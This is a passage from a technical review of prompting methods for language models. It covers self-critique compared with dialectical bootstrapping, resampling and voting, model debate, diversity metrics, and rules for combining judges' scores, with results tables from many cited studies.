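Researchers need to correct separately for differences in how strict the personas are. For marks and forecasts, they can subtract each persona's average offset, as Sunkavalli did for models that marked essays. For verdicts, they can ask for a score instead of a yes or no and use separate examples to choose each persona's passing score. If the panel's advantage disappears after this correction, the personas differed only in strictness.

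For multiple-choice questions, researchers could count how often two personas choose the same answer when both are wrong, as Kim and colleagues did for different models. This avoids treating two personas as alike merely because both are accurate, but it does not work for yes/no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same.

The comparison also needs a panel of irrelevant personas, such as five people who differ only in their favourite colour. If five economists do no better than this panel, any improvement comes from varying the prompt rather than from the economists' expertise.

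## Whether a model that argues against its own answer gives a second opinion

A prompt can ask a model to argue against its first answer and then give a second, without assigning it a new persona. Psychologists developed a similar method for people, called dialectical bootstrapping, which averages a person's first and second estimates. In self-critique, developed by AI researchers, the model's revised answer usually replaces its first.

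### The two procedures side by side

| Step | Dialectical bootstrapping | Typical self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make an estimate | Answer the question |
| 2 | Assume that the estimate is wrong | Look for problems in the answer, sometimes with the option of finding none |
| 3 | Think of reasons and decide whether it was too high or too low | Write a critique |
| 4 | Make a second estimate from the new point of view | Write a revised answer |
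| 5 | Average the two | Keep the revised answer and discard the first |

A second answer has to be better than the first to replace it, but it can be worse if the two estimates are averaged and its error is different enough.

Suppose an exam script deserves 30 points out of 40, but a model gives it 34. The model then criticises its mark and gives another.

| Second mark | Error after replacing | Error after averaging |
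|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 6 | 1 |
| 38 | 8 | 6 |
| 16 | 14 | 5 |

In the second row, the critique correctly lowers the first mark, but by too much. Replacing 34 with 24 makes the error larger, while averaging the two gives 29, which is almost right.

Replacing the first mark with the second improves on it if the second is between 26 and 34. Averaging the two improves on it if the second is between 18 and 34, a range twice as wide. Replacing is better than averaging only when the second mark is between about 28.7 and 34, where the critique has moved the mark in the right direction without overshooting much.

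The same comparison works for a whole set of questions. Let r be the second answer's typical error divided by the first's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Replacing multiplies the first answer's mean squared error by r², and averaging multiplies it by (1 + r² + 2ρr)/4. Averaging is therefore better when

r > (ρ + √(ρ² + 3))/3

Suppose the first answer's typical error is 10 and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the answer revised after the critique. Replacing the first answer with the revised one is better than averaging the two only if the revised answer's typical error is below about 7.7. If the correlation is 0.9, it has to be below about 9.5.

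Averaging doesn't work for labels or exact answers. If a model first chooses B and then C, the vote is tied, and the user has to choose one or ask again. Most research on self-critique uses questions of this kind, so it tests whether the second answer is better than the first, which is a harder test than Herzog and Hertwig's participants faced.

### Early gains and the objections to them

In 2023 Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer several times. Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, which adds a memory of past failures. Both teams reported that the model's answers improved.

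Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, recounts the two main objections that followed. Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that asking a model to correct itself often made its answers worse unless it was told whether the first one was right. Many of the earlier gains had come from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. Only wrong answers were revised, so revision could not lower accuracy. In 2024, a survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues found that reported gains often depended on reliable outside feedback, which users usually lack.

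The other objection is that critiques and revisions use tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes, and the model could have used them to answer the question several more times. Mirzaei tested this with three small Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). Each answered 150 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a selection of competition problems.

In Self-Refine, the model answered once, then critiqued and revised its answer three times. For the baseline, Mirzaei drew up to 16 independent answers to each problem and calculated how accurate a vote would be if it used as many tokens as Self-Refine.

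| Model and benchmark | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine used about five to six times as many tokens as a single answer, but solved exactly the same number of problems in five of the six cases. The model either left nearly all its answers unchanged or made as many answers wrong as it corrected. In three of the six comparisons, including both with the largest model, Self-Refine did worse than the vote by too much to be due to chance.

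Reflexion normally lets the model decide whether to try again. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried. When Mirzaei forced it and the larger models to reflect and retry three times, none of them solved more problems than with a single answer. On MATH-500, the 7B model scored 10.1 points below a vote that used the same compute.

Mirzaei tested seven methods against resampling in 36 comparisons, and none was reliably better. But the models were small and old, and they were prompted only to give a critique or make a new attempt, not to argue for the opposite answer as a devil's advocate would.

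Mirzaei had each model pick the best of eight answers it had written, and compared that pick with the most frequent answer among the eight. Herzog and Hertwig gave their students a similar choice between using their own judgment and averaging two estimates. The most frequent answer was correct more often than the model's pick in all six cases. The 3B model solved 52.0% of the MATH-500 problems by picking and 69.3% by using the most frequent answer. For the 7B model, the difference was only one or two points and could have been due to chance.

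### When a second look improves the answer

Self-critique works better if the model can check its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks whose answers are easy to check and tasks whose answers are not. One task was to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by going through the formula. Other tasks were multiple-choice questions, some requiring difficult reasoning and others taken from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam.

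| Model and task | First answer correct | Fixed | Spoiled | Revised answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions | 13.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |

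On the formulas, revision removed about two thirds of the models' errors on average and made correct answers wrong on at most 2.1% of all questions. On the multiple-choice questions, that figure rose to as much as 13.3%. DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still corrected clearly more answers than they made wrong, but for the other three models the difference could be due to chance.

The average gain from revision was larger on subtasks of the reasoning benchmark whose answers two strong models had rated as easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

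The spoiled answers show that a critique can change a judgment without improving it. At least one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's two answers to the expert questions was correct 44.7% of the time, about ten percentage points more than the first answer alone. Always using the second answer gained only 1.2 points. The correlation between the two answers being right was about 0.56, low enough for a second answer to be useful if a third could settle the disagreements. Stav and colleagues did not test voting or compare their results with resampling, so asking the question again without a critique might have produced the same gains.

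Frequent revision can also be a warning sign. In Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue to help another find target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns after reviewing it. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, although the decline could be due to chance.

### Models trained to reason and to check themselves

Reasoning models often check their work before they answer, so one might expect them to make better use of a second attempt. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with a series of answers in which the model could see its previous attempts. The study tested Gemini 2.5 and several smaller open models on competition mathematics and programming, with the same number of answers for each method.

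Independent answers produced better results. In mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer" also worked better than one telling the model to find problems in its previous response and improve it. With the fault-finding prompt, some Qwen models became less accurate as the series continued. This is the clearest available test of telling strong reasoning models to look for faults in their own answers. However, the mathematics test had only 30 problems, and the comparison used equal numbers of answers rather than equal amounts of computation.

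Gu and colleagues initially combined the independent answers but used only the last answer in each series. Voting over the series did not close the gap, so the missing vote does not fully explain it. They also put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant computer code before the question, and the model's accuracy hardly changed, so a longer context alone was not the cause.

The more likely cause is that the later answers resembled the earlier ones. In one series, a model's seventh answer to a counting problem was 147, when the correct answer was 735. It then gave nearly the same solution and got 147 again. When the models could see previous solutions, they reasoned less, and the text of their answers became more similar. Gu and colleagues also found activity inside one model that is typical of components that copy patterns from earlier text, whether or not the previous answers were right.

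Seeing earlier solutions sometimes helped. In programming, it made a single new answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate. But when Gu and colleagues selected the best of several answers, the result was better if the model had not seen earlier solutions, because seeing them made its answers less varied.

Feedback from outside can change this. Unlike a model's own critique, an error message contains new evidence about the program. When the model was shown the programs' errors on all the tests, including hidden ones, the series caught up with independent answers for two of the three models tested. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that code repair with error messages matched or beat resampling for three of four models and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens.

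Training can help too. *PAG* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to check and correct its own solutions. On MATH-500, a vote over eight corrected answers was more accurate than independent sampling with four times the budget. Each corrected answer replaced one first answer in the vote and did not have to settle the question alone. The result shows that self-correction can work, but changing only the prompt doesn't provide the benefit of this training.

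### Finding reasons against a right answer

Asking people for reasons against their own answer is meant to bring useful facts to mind. But a language model can also write a plausible case for a wrong answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such a case makes the model change its answer.

The researchers used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one session, a model wrote an argument for a particular wrong option. In another, it answered the question normally, and if the answer was right, they showed it the argument and asked again.

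| Model | Right answers abandoned | Abandoned when told it had written the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |

Longer arguments made little difference on average. All seven models abandoned more right answers when told that they had written the argument. Kumaran and colleagues had found that a model held on to a visible answer only if the prompt presented the answer as the model's own. In both experiments, the models gave more weight to text that the prompt attributed to them.

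This test makes having a model argue against its own answer look especially dangerous, because it includes only questions the model had answered correctly, and every argument supports a wrong answer. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes. In ordinary use, some first answers would be wrong, and some counterarguments would correct them. Still, the results suggest that a model's acceptance of an objection is weak evidence that the objection is right. A user who replaces an answer whenever the model accepts its own criticism will lose many good answers.

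For numerical estimates, averaging limits the damage, because the first answer still counts for half.

### Merging opposing views

The method in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models* (Abdali, Goksen and colleagues, 2025) sounds closest to dialectical bootstrapping. It is based on Hegel's account of how ideas develop. The model starts with a proposition, imagines someone who has noticed a defect in it, and writes an opposing view. It then writes a third view that is supposed to unify the two. The process can repeat, with the third view as the next proposition.

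The model generates the third view as a new answer rather than averaging the first two. If the proposition is 34 and the opposing view is 24, the model may decide on 29, but it may also return to 34 or choose 24. Any error in how it weighs the two arguments affects the final answer.

Abdali and colleagues compared this method with asking the question directly and with giving the model worked examples first. They used GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in similar problems.

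| Model and benchmark | Question only | Worked examples | Dialectical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 86.3% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o, GSM-Symbolic | 75.8% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 82.8% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM-Symbolic | 51.3% | 52.7% | 63.0% |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 86.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% |

The gains on GSM-Symbolic are substantial and cannot be dismissed as random variation. But the dialectical method produces several long texts for every question, while each alternative produces one answer. Abdali and colleagues left out voting to isolate the effect of self-reflection, so they did not measure the effect of the additional computation.

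Mirzaei's results suggest that it could be large. The 7B Qwen2.5 model solved 90.1% of Mirzaei's GSM8K problems with single samples and 93.4% with a vote of 16. The dialectical method's 91.7% came from different prompts and a different selection of problems, so the figures are not directly comparable, but ordinary resampling might well have achieved a similar score.

Abdali and colleagues also used the method to generate scientific ideas. The objections sometimes started repeating after several rounds. Increasing the randomness of the objections made the opposing view differ more from the first, but the unified view then tended to be just a statement that there were two perspectives.

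### Asking for several estimates at once

Another way to imitate an inner crowd is to ask for several estimates in one answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) had models give five estimates of a probability, sometimes with a weight for each.

One question described a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol said 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights that produced an average of 1.925%. The model could see each estimate while writing the next, so the five form a range around one judgment rather than five separate attempts.

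In another part of the study, Jhang tested the effect of the weights on problems with known correct probabilities. Compared with asking for five estimates and averaging them equally, asking for weights as well increased the error by

- 2.75 percentage points on problems that required combining a general frequency with specific evidence, and
- 2.05 points on problems that described the same quantity in different ways.

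It also increased the gap between answers to the different descriptions by 3.88 points.

Asking for weights made the estimates themselves worse, while applying the weights made little difference. In the answers that included weights, Jhang found that the weighted average and the plain average of the same five numbers differed by less than 0.07 points on each measure. Discarding the weights afterwards therefore could not correct the estimates.

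Prompting the model to work through a short calculation, broken into arithmetic steps, worked better than asking for a longer list of estimates and brought the error almost as low as it could go. When a problem has a known method, using it removes an error that five guesses would share.

### Hearing both sides from someone else

In a debate, other models can argue for each answer, so the judge does not have to argue against itself. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

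| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People and GPT-5.2 both improved with the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though chance could explain the decline (p = 0.068). In most other settings with model judges, the debate brought no comparable improvement. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast between people and models in the case of GPT-5.2, but debate did not reliably improve models' judgment.

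The comparison favours people in one respect, because they were wrong more than half the time at first, while the two models were already right about 85% of the time. A debate could therefore correct more of the people's answers and spoil fewer.

When a single adviser argued for one answer, people's accuracy changed from 51.3% to 48.8%, so having more to read was not enough to improve it. The improvement may have come from hearing both sides. Dialectical bootstrapping also gives a person two sides, but that person has to supply both, so the argument will lack any fact they don't know.

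Debates between models can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025) found that, compared with a single answer on GSM8K, debate corrected 19.1% of all answers, made 14.0% wrong, and used more than five times as many tokens. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate was only slightly better than voting on average when both had equal budgets.

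Fan and colleagues use self-critique to help decide when to seek another opinion, rather than as the second opinion itself. Their prompt makes a model justify its answer, argue for a plausible alternative and state its confidence in each. A small program then checks the response for signs of hesitation, such as hedging words, and starts a debate only if the answer seems both doubtful and correctable. This method used up to 92% fewer tokens than other methods.

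### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run Herzog and Hertwig's full procedure, including the average, on a language model. Product on Purpose's *Dialectical Bootstrapping*, a guide for AI agents, gives the whole procedure but notes that all the evidence for it comes from people. In its worked example, an agent estimates that 4% of a product's free users will become paying customers, argues against this, and changes the estimate to 2%. Its final answer is the average, 3%. The guide says the two estimates bracket a plausible truth, but checking this would require the actual rate.

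A proper test would use several hundred numerical questions whose answers the model has not learned, such as statistics published after its training ended. The dates in the Basel experiment would be unsuitable, since a current model probably knows most of them. After a first estimate, the same model would make four different second estimates, each starting from that first one:

| Second estimate | What the model can see |
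|---|---|
| Plain resample | The question |
| Plain re-estimate | The question, the first estimate and its reasoning |
| Dialectical, same context | The same, with the instruction to assume that the estimate is wrong |
| Dialectical, fresh context | The question, the first number without its reasoning, and the same instruction |

Researchers would average each second estimate with the first. Comparing the two middle rows would separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of seeing the first estimate, which the original human experiment could not do. The last row would test whether removing the earlier reasoning helps the model find different reasons. Its prompt still includes the first estimate because the model needs to see what it is arguing against.

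Researchers could also use the same answers to test replacing the first estimate with the second. For each version, they should report the error of the second estimate alone, its correlation with the first, and how often the true value lies between the two. Otherwise they could not tell whether an average improved because the second estimate was more accurate or because it was wrong in a different way.

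A dialectical estimate requires more text than a plain answer, so the comparison should give both methods the same number of tokens. Suppose the critique uses enough tokens for three additional plain answers, so that the alternative is an average of five resampled answers instead of two. If a single answer has a typical error of 10 and resampled errors correlate at 0.9, the mean squared error is 95 for the average of two and 92 for the average of five. A dialectical estimate whose error has a correlation of 0.5 with the first answer's would then need a typical error below about 12.1 for its average with the first answer to beat five resampled answers, compared with 12.5 to beat two. The threshold drops only slightly here because additional copies of a highly correlated estimate add so little. In Mirzaei's mathematics problems, additional answers helped much more, so self-critique had a harder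 baseline to beat.

Researchers should also analyse easy and hard questions separately, ranking difficulty by the spread of the resampled estimates, which doesn't require the correct answers. If models behave like the people who answered as a disagreeing friend, the dialectical average will do better on the hard questions and worse on the easy ones, and an overall average could hide both effects. A question would look easy by this measure if the model gave nearly the same wrong number every time, so researchers should also rank the questions by the actual error of the estimates.

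## Whether less correlated answers make the combined answer better

Several changes to the prompt or context make a model's errors less correlated, and supporters of reframing expect this to improve the combined answer. Critics respond that the altered prompts may produce weaker answers, and that resampling may already bring the same gain with less effort. Competition mathematics is a convenient test because every problem has one correct answer and entrants routinely combine answers by voting.

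### Giving each voter a different strategy

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes more than 23 experiments from a contest to build a program that solves 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. Each entry had five hours on one graphics processor. Nitarach ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, eight times per problem at temperature 1. The model could write and run code, and the final answer came from a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts.

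Nitarach expected the vote to improve if the attempts used different strategies. One new prompt told the model to solve small cases and look for a pattern, another to work backwards from the constraints, and a third to classify the problem and apply the usual technique for its type.

| Attempts at each problem | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Eight with the original prompt | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
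| Five original, one of each new prompt | 40 |
| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two with each of the four prompts | 38 |
| Eight small cases | 37 |
| Eight backwards | 39 |
| Eight classify | 36 |

With a prompt to write code first, the model scored 41, which looked like an improvement, but two repeat runs scored 38 and 34. Nitarach concluded that the idea was wrong and gave two reasons. At temperature 1, the model already takes different paths from the same prompt, so its errors are nearly uncorrelated and there is little correlation for new prompts to reduce. The new prompts are also weaker than the original, so each one lowers accuracy.

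Changing the model mattered much more than changing the prompts, an effect Nitarach puts at about 2 points either way. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts, averaged 31.0 over three runs, about 8 points below the larger model. Giving the smaller model 32 attempts lowered its score to 26, because each attempt then had less time.

### How well the explanation holds up

Runs of the unchanged baseline had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and Nitarach ran most of the variants only once, so a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. The experiment makes a large gain from mixing strategies unlikely, but it can't exclude a gain of one or two problems. The 8-point gap between the two models is useful to someone choosing between them, but not to someone who already runs the best model available.

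The claim that the errors were already uncorrelated has a more serious problem. If v of N attempts at a problem are correct and p = v/N, Nitarach estimates the correlation as

[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / (p(1 − p))

Substituting v/N for p reduces this to −1/(N − 1), whatever the value of v. The result is always −0.14 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three. All 19 estimates were negative, as they would be for any model and any prompt. The calculation also leaves out problems that every attempt solved or every attempt failed, which contribute most to the correlation across problems. Bay and Yearick found that this correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61 in stored answers from two Llama models to two sets of mathematics problems, so new prompts may have had plenty of correlation to reduce.

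The claim that the new prompts were too weak is more plausible, and the break-even condition shows what it would take to overcome this. For answers that are right or wrong, the squared error is 1 or 0, so the mean squared error is simply the share of wrong answers. The condition for beating a resampled answer then becomes

reduction in shared failures > half the second prompt's extra failures

where a shared failure is a problem that both answers get wrong. The three new prompts solved 2 fewer problems than the original on average. If single attempts differ by about as much, pairing an original answer with a new one pays only if it removes more than one shared failure in 50 problems. Nitarach's experiment was too noisy to detect such a small change.

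The equal mix of four prompts solved 38 problems, and the four prompts used separately averaged 37.8. This is consistent with mixing bringing the accuracy loss and no benefit from lower correlation, though a single run isn't enough to confirm it. At temperature 0.5, where the model's own randomness is lower and mixing should help most, the equal mix solved 36 problems and the original prompt solved 38.

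### Lower correlation can make a vote worse

The effective number of judgments describes how precise an average is, but a large vote settles on the most common answer to each question. Bay and Yearick use the term "modal ceiling" for the share of questions where that answer is correct.

For yes/no questions, *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that models with the same single-answer accuracy of 75% can gain from more votes, lose from them, or lose at first and gain later. Three simple cases show how little the correlation reveals:

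| Chance of a right answer | Error correlation | Single answer right | Large vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every question | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 100% on 60% of questions, 37.5% on the rest | 0.5 | 75% | 60% |
| 100% on 75% of questions, 0% on the rest | 1 | 75% | 75% |

In the middle row, the answers are much less correlated than in the last row, but the vote is worse. The model answers the harder questions correctly 37.5% of the time, and voting discards these correct answers.

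When a question has more than two possible answers, adding a second prompt can raise the highest accuracy that voting can reach, even if the second prompt is no more accurate than the first. For example, half of the votes could come from prompt A and half from prompt B.

| Answer | Prompt A | Prompt B | A and B mixed | Weaker B | A and weaker B mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 35% | 35% | 35% | 15% | 25% |
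| Wrong answer X | 45% | 10% | 27.5% | 10% | 27.5% |
| Wrong answer Y | 10% | 45% | 27.5% | 45% | 27.5% |
| Many others | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 20% |

A large vote using either prompt alone gives the wrong answer. The first mixture gives the right one because the most common wrong answer differs between the two prompts, which splits the wrong votes. The mixture would fail if B were right only 15% of the time, or if both prompts had the same most common wrong answer.

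Experiments suggest that perturbations more reliably put a right answer in the set than make it the most common one. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a different idea for solving the problem before each attempt. With 100 attempts at each competition mathematics problem, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 73% to as much as 79%. When they chose the answer by vote, the perturbed prompts did not consistently improve on resampling.

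Adding ideas about the problem itself to the prompt helped most, while adding unrelated text, such as baking suggestions, or repeating the question word for word did not help. On a set of programming tasks, role descriptions such as "mentor" raised the share of tasks solved at least once only from 82.1% to 82.6%, while instructions on how to approach the task raised it to 89.9%.

Users can benefit from these extra solutions if they can recognize them, for example by running a program against tests. Otherwise, many right answers go unused. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), majority votes over 16 answers were right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in 43% of cases. Nitarach cites the contest organizers' estimate that gpt-oss-120b solves about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts. That is about six more than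 it solved by voting in an average run.

Bay and Yearick propose testing directly whether varied prompts raise the modal ceiling. Researchers would draw at least 256 answers to each of 200 or more problems, using several temperatures and prompt mixtures, and check whether a wider spread of answers goes with a more accurate vote. Bay and Yearick have published their prediction but have not yet run the test.

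### When diversity is mostly inaccuracy

A panel can look diverse because its members make many mistakes. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined every group of three models from pools of 20 to 30 on three benchmarks. In every group, at least one member could correct a mistake by the most accurate member. Yet the group's vote beat its most accurate member in only 9.95% of groups on a broad knowledge test, 4.68% on questions about common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required combining several documents.

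This comparison is demanding because it assumes that the user knows which model is best. When Kim used half of the questions to choose the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote, the figures rose to about 16%, 13% and 3%. The two less accurate members outvoted the best one's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong answers.

One of the measures Kim tested, strict diversity, is the share of questions that two models do not both answer correctly. It follows from the definition that

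strict diversity = 2 × (1 − average accuracy) − share of questions both get wrong

Two models that are each right 90% of the time and both wrong on 5% of questions have a strict diversity of 15%. If they were each right 60% of the time and both wrong on 25% of questions, their strict diversity would rise to 55%, even though they would fail together five times as often. Across Kim's groups, strict diversity had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so it measured almost nothing else.

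Shared failures are more informative. A vote of three, counted as right when at least two members are right, has an error rate of

3D − 2F

where D is the share of questions that a pair of members both get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the share that all three get wrong. A mistake that only one member makes does not enter the formula. After allowing for the best and average accuracy of each group, Kim found that groups with more shared failures gained less from voting. The relation was clear on two benchmarks and too weak on the third to exclude chance.

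Kim tested different models, but the formulas apply equally to prompts. If a persona makes a model less accurate, the model's answers will differ more from its original ones, and a measure based on disagreement will count that difference as diversity. Counting the questions that both prompts get wrong avoids this mistake.

### When plain resampling is enough

The case for perturbation also depends on how much resampling alone helps, and two studies of models as judges seem to disagree on this. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four replies to each of about 1,700 queries on a scale of 1 to 10. The reply with the highest score was the best one 71.7% of the time when each reply was scored once, and 81.5% of the time when each reply's score was the mean of eight.

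*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) found no significant gain from taking a majority vote over up to seven judgments. Four models decided whether 900 conversations with mathematics students met criteria such as a correct explanation, and three human raters gave the reference verdicts. Frohn measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Single judgments had a κ of 0.70 to 0.76 with the human verdicts, and voting raised this by at most 0.02.

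Repeated judgments by the same model agreed with each other much more closely than with people's, scoring between 0.89 and 0.97 on a related measure. Voting therefore had little noise to remove, and the model repeated most of its disagreements with people every time. Letting GPT-5.4 reason a little before judging raised its κ from 0.70 to 0.76, far more than voting did.

Lail and Markham's scores also varied little, with an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points. But the task was to find the best of four replies, and single whole-number scores tied in 20.4% of cases, which the researchers counted as wrong. Averaging reduced ties to 4.5%. For example, if a better reply scores 8 four times in five and 9 otherwise, and a rival always scores 8, single scores tie 80% of the time but means of eight scores tie only 17% of the time.

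Much of the gain therefore comes from breaking ties. Outright wrong choices rose from 7.9% to 14.0% because some ties broke the wrong way. If every tie had been between the best reply and one other, breaking ties by coin toss would have raised the result to about 82% with a single score and about 84% with eight, a difference of only 2 points.

Lail and Markham also tested two changes to the prompt. Showing the judge another reply with its score improved single judgments by one or two points but made no real difference to the mean of eight judgments, so resampling had already brought that gain. Adding a sentence about what mattered for the type of query, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, improved the mean of eight by 2.1 points. This gain came from improving the prompt, without varying it between judgments.

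### Mean, median, majority or weighted vote

The rule for combining judgments can change the verdict even when the judgments stay the same. If three judges score an answer 8, 8 and 3, and the pass mark is 7, the answer passes by majority vote but fails on its average score of about 6.3.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.3 | Fail |
| Median | 8 | Pass |
| Majority of the three verdicts | 2 to 1 | Pass |
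| Weighted vote, if the third judge is right 90% of the time and the others 65% | 2.2 to 1.2 | Fail |

The mean score is usually best for ranking because it keeps small differences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares ways of choosing between two replies using the probability that a judge assigned to each score, instead of one score drawn at random. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the most probable score chose the better reply 84.0% of the time, the median 84.6%, the mean rounded to a whole number 85.2%, and the unrounded mean 88.0%.

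Nearly all of the gain from 84.0% to 88.0% came from the 17% of pairs where the most probable scores tied. The mean chose correctly on 72% of those pairs. Ties counted as half right rather than wrong, so this added about 3.7 points. Using the mean also needs only one call per reply, if the provider reveals the probabilities. The gain was smaller when the model explained its reasoning before giving a score, because it then put nearly all the probability on one score.

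The median is safer than the mean when one judgment may be very wrong, as with the estimates of marbles in a jar. It also suits yes/no decisions, where it equals the majority decision. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice by language models, takes the median of three judges for this reason. If two judges find that the model raised a required issue and one does not, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, which matches no judge's decision. On two of the test's measures, the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

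A majority gives every judge the same weight. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) proves that this is the best rule when all the judges are equally reliable and their errors are symmetric, and that it generally is not otherwise. For independent yes/no judgments, when both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is

ln(p / (1 − p))

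A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 65% accuracy gets 0.6, so the most accurate judge in the table outweighs the other two combined. Following that judge gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a plain majority vote.

Weights usually matter less for several prompts to one model, because their accuracies tend to be closer. Prompts that are right 79% and 71% of the time get weights of 1.3 and 0.9, so no single prompt in that range can outvote two others. Weighting also requires examples with known answers, and the formula overstates how much evidence two agreeing prompts add when their errors are correlated.

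### Disagreement as a warning

Even when the answers do not improve the verdict, disagreement among them can show which verdicts are fragile. The usual measure of agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one. If that share falls below a chosen threshold, the user checks the case or leaves it undecided.

The strict and lenient judges in the earlier example of 100 solutions show the difference between the two uses. Taking the majority vote left the number of correct verdicts at 80. But the majority was right on 50 of the 54 solutions where all three judges agreed, and on only 30 of the other 46. Disagreement between personas that only shift the threshold can therefore still identify borderline cases.

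*Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested thresholds on 500 reports about heart patients. A small Llama model repeatedly extracted three facts from each report.

| Fact | Single answer right | Most common answer right | Right when agreement passed a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blood pumped out by the left ventricle | 94% | 94% | 98% |
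| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Leakage of the mitral valve | 70% | 74% | 93% |

Voting alone helped little. Leaving doubtful cases undecided made the remaining answers much more reliable, but people then have to settle the doubtful cases.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues also explain when the warning fails. They divide answers to a question into the right one, the most tempting wrong one and all others. Let δ be the share of the tempting wrong answer among the first two kinds. If the other answers are too scattered ever to be unanimous, the chance that a unanimous answer from n attempts is right is

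(1 − δ)ⁿ / ((1 − δ)ⁿ + δⁿ)

Suppose δ is the chance that an attempt gives the tempting wrong answer rather than the right one. If five attempts all agree, their answer has a 98.6% chance of being correct when δ is 0.3, but a 1.4% chance when δ is 0.7. Random guesses make unanimous answers rarer but not less reliable. When the wrong answer is tempting enough to be more likely than the right one, more resampling only makes it look more certain.

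Perturbed prompts might reveal some of these errors. Rajamohan, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications*, reworded each of 179 questions about business data 15 times. For each version, the model chose where to look up the data. The most common choice was right for 166 questions and wrong for 13. The published percentages imply the following counts:

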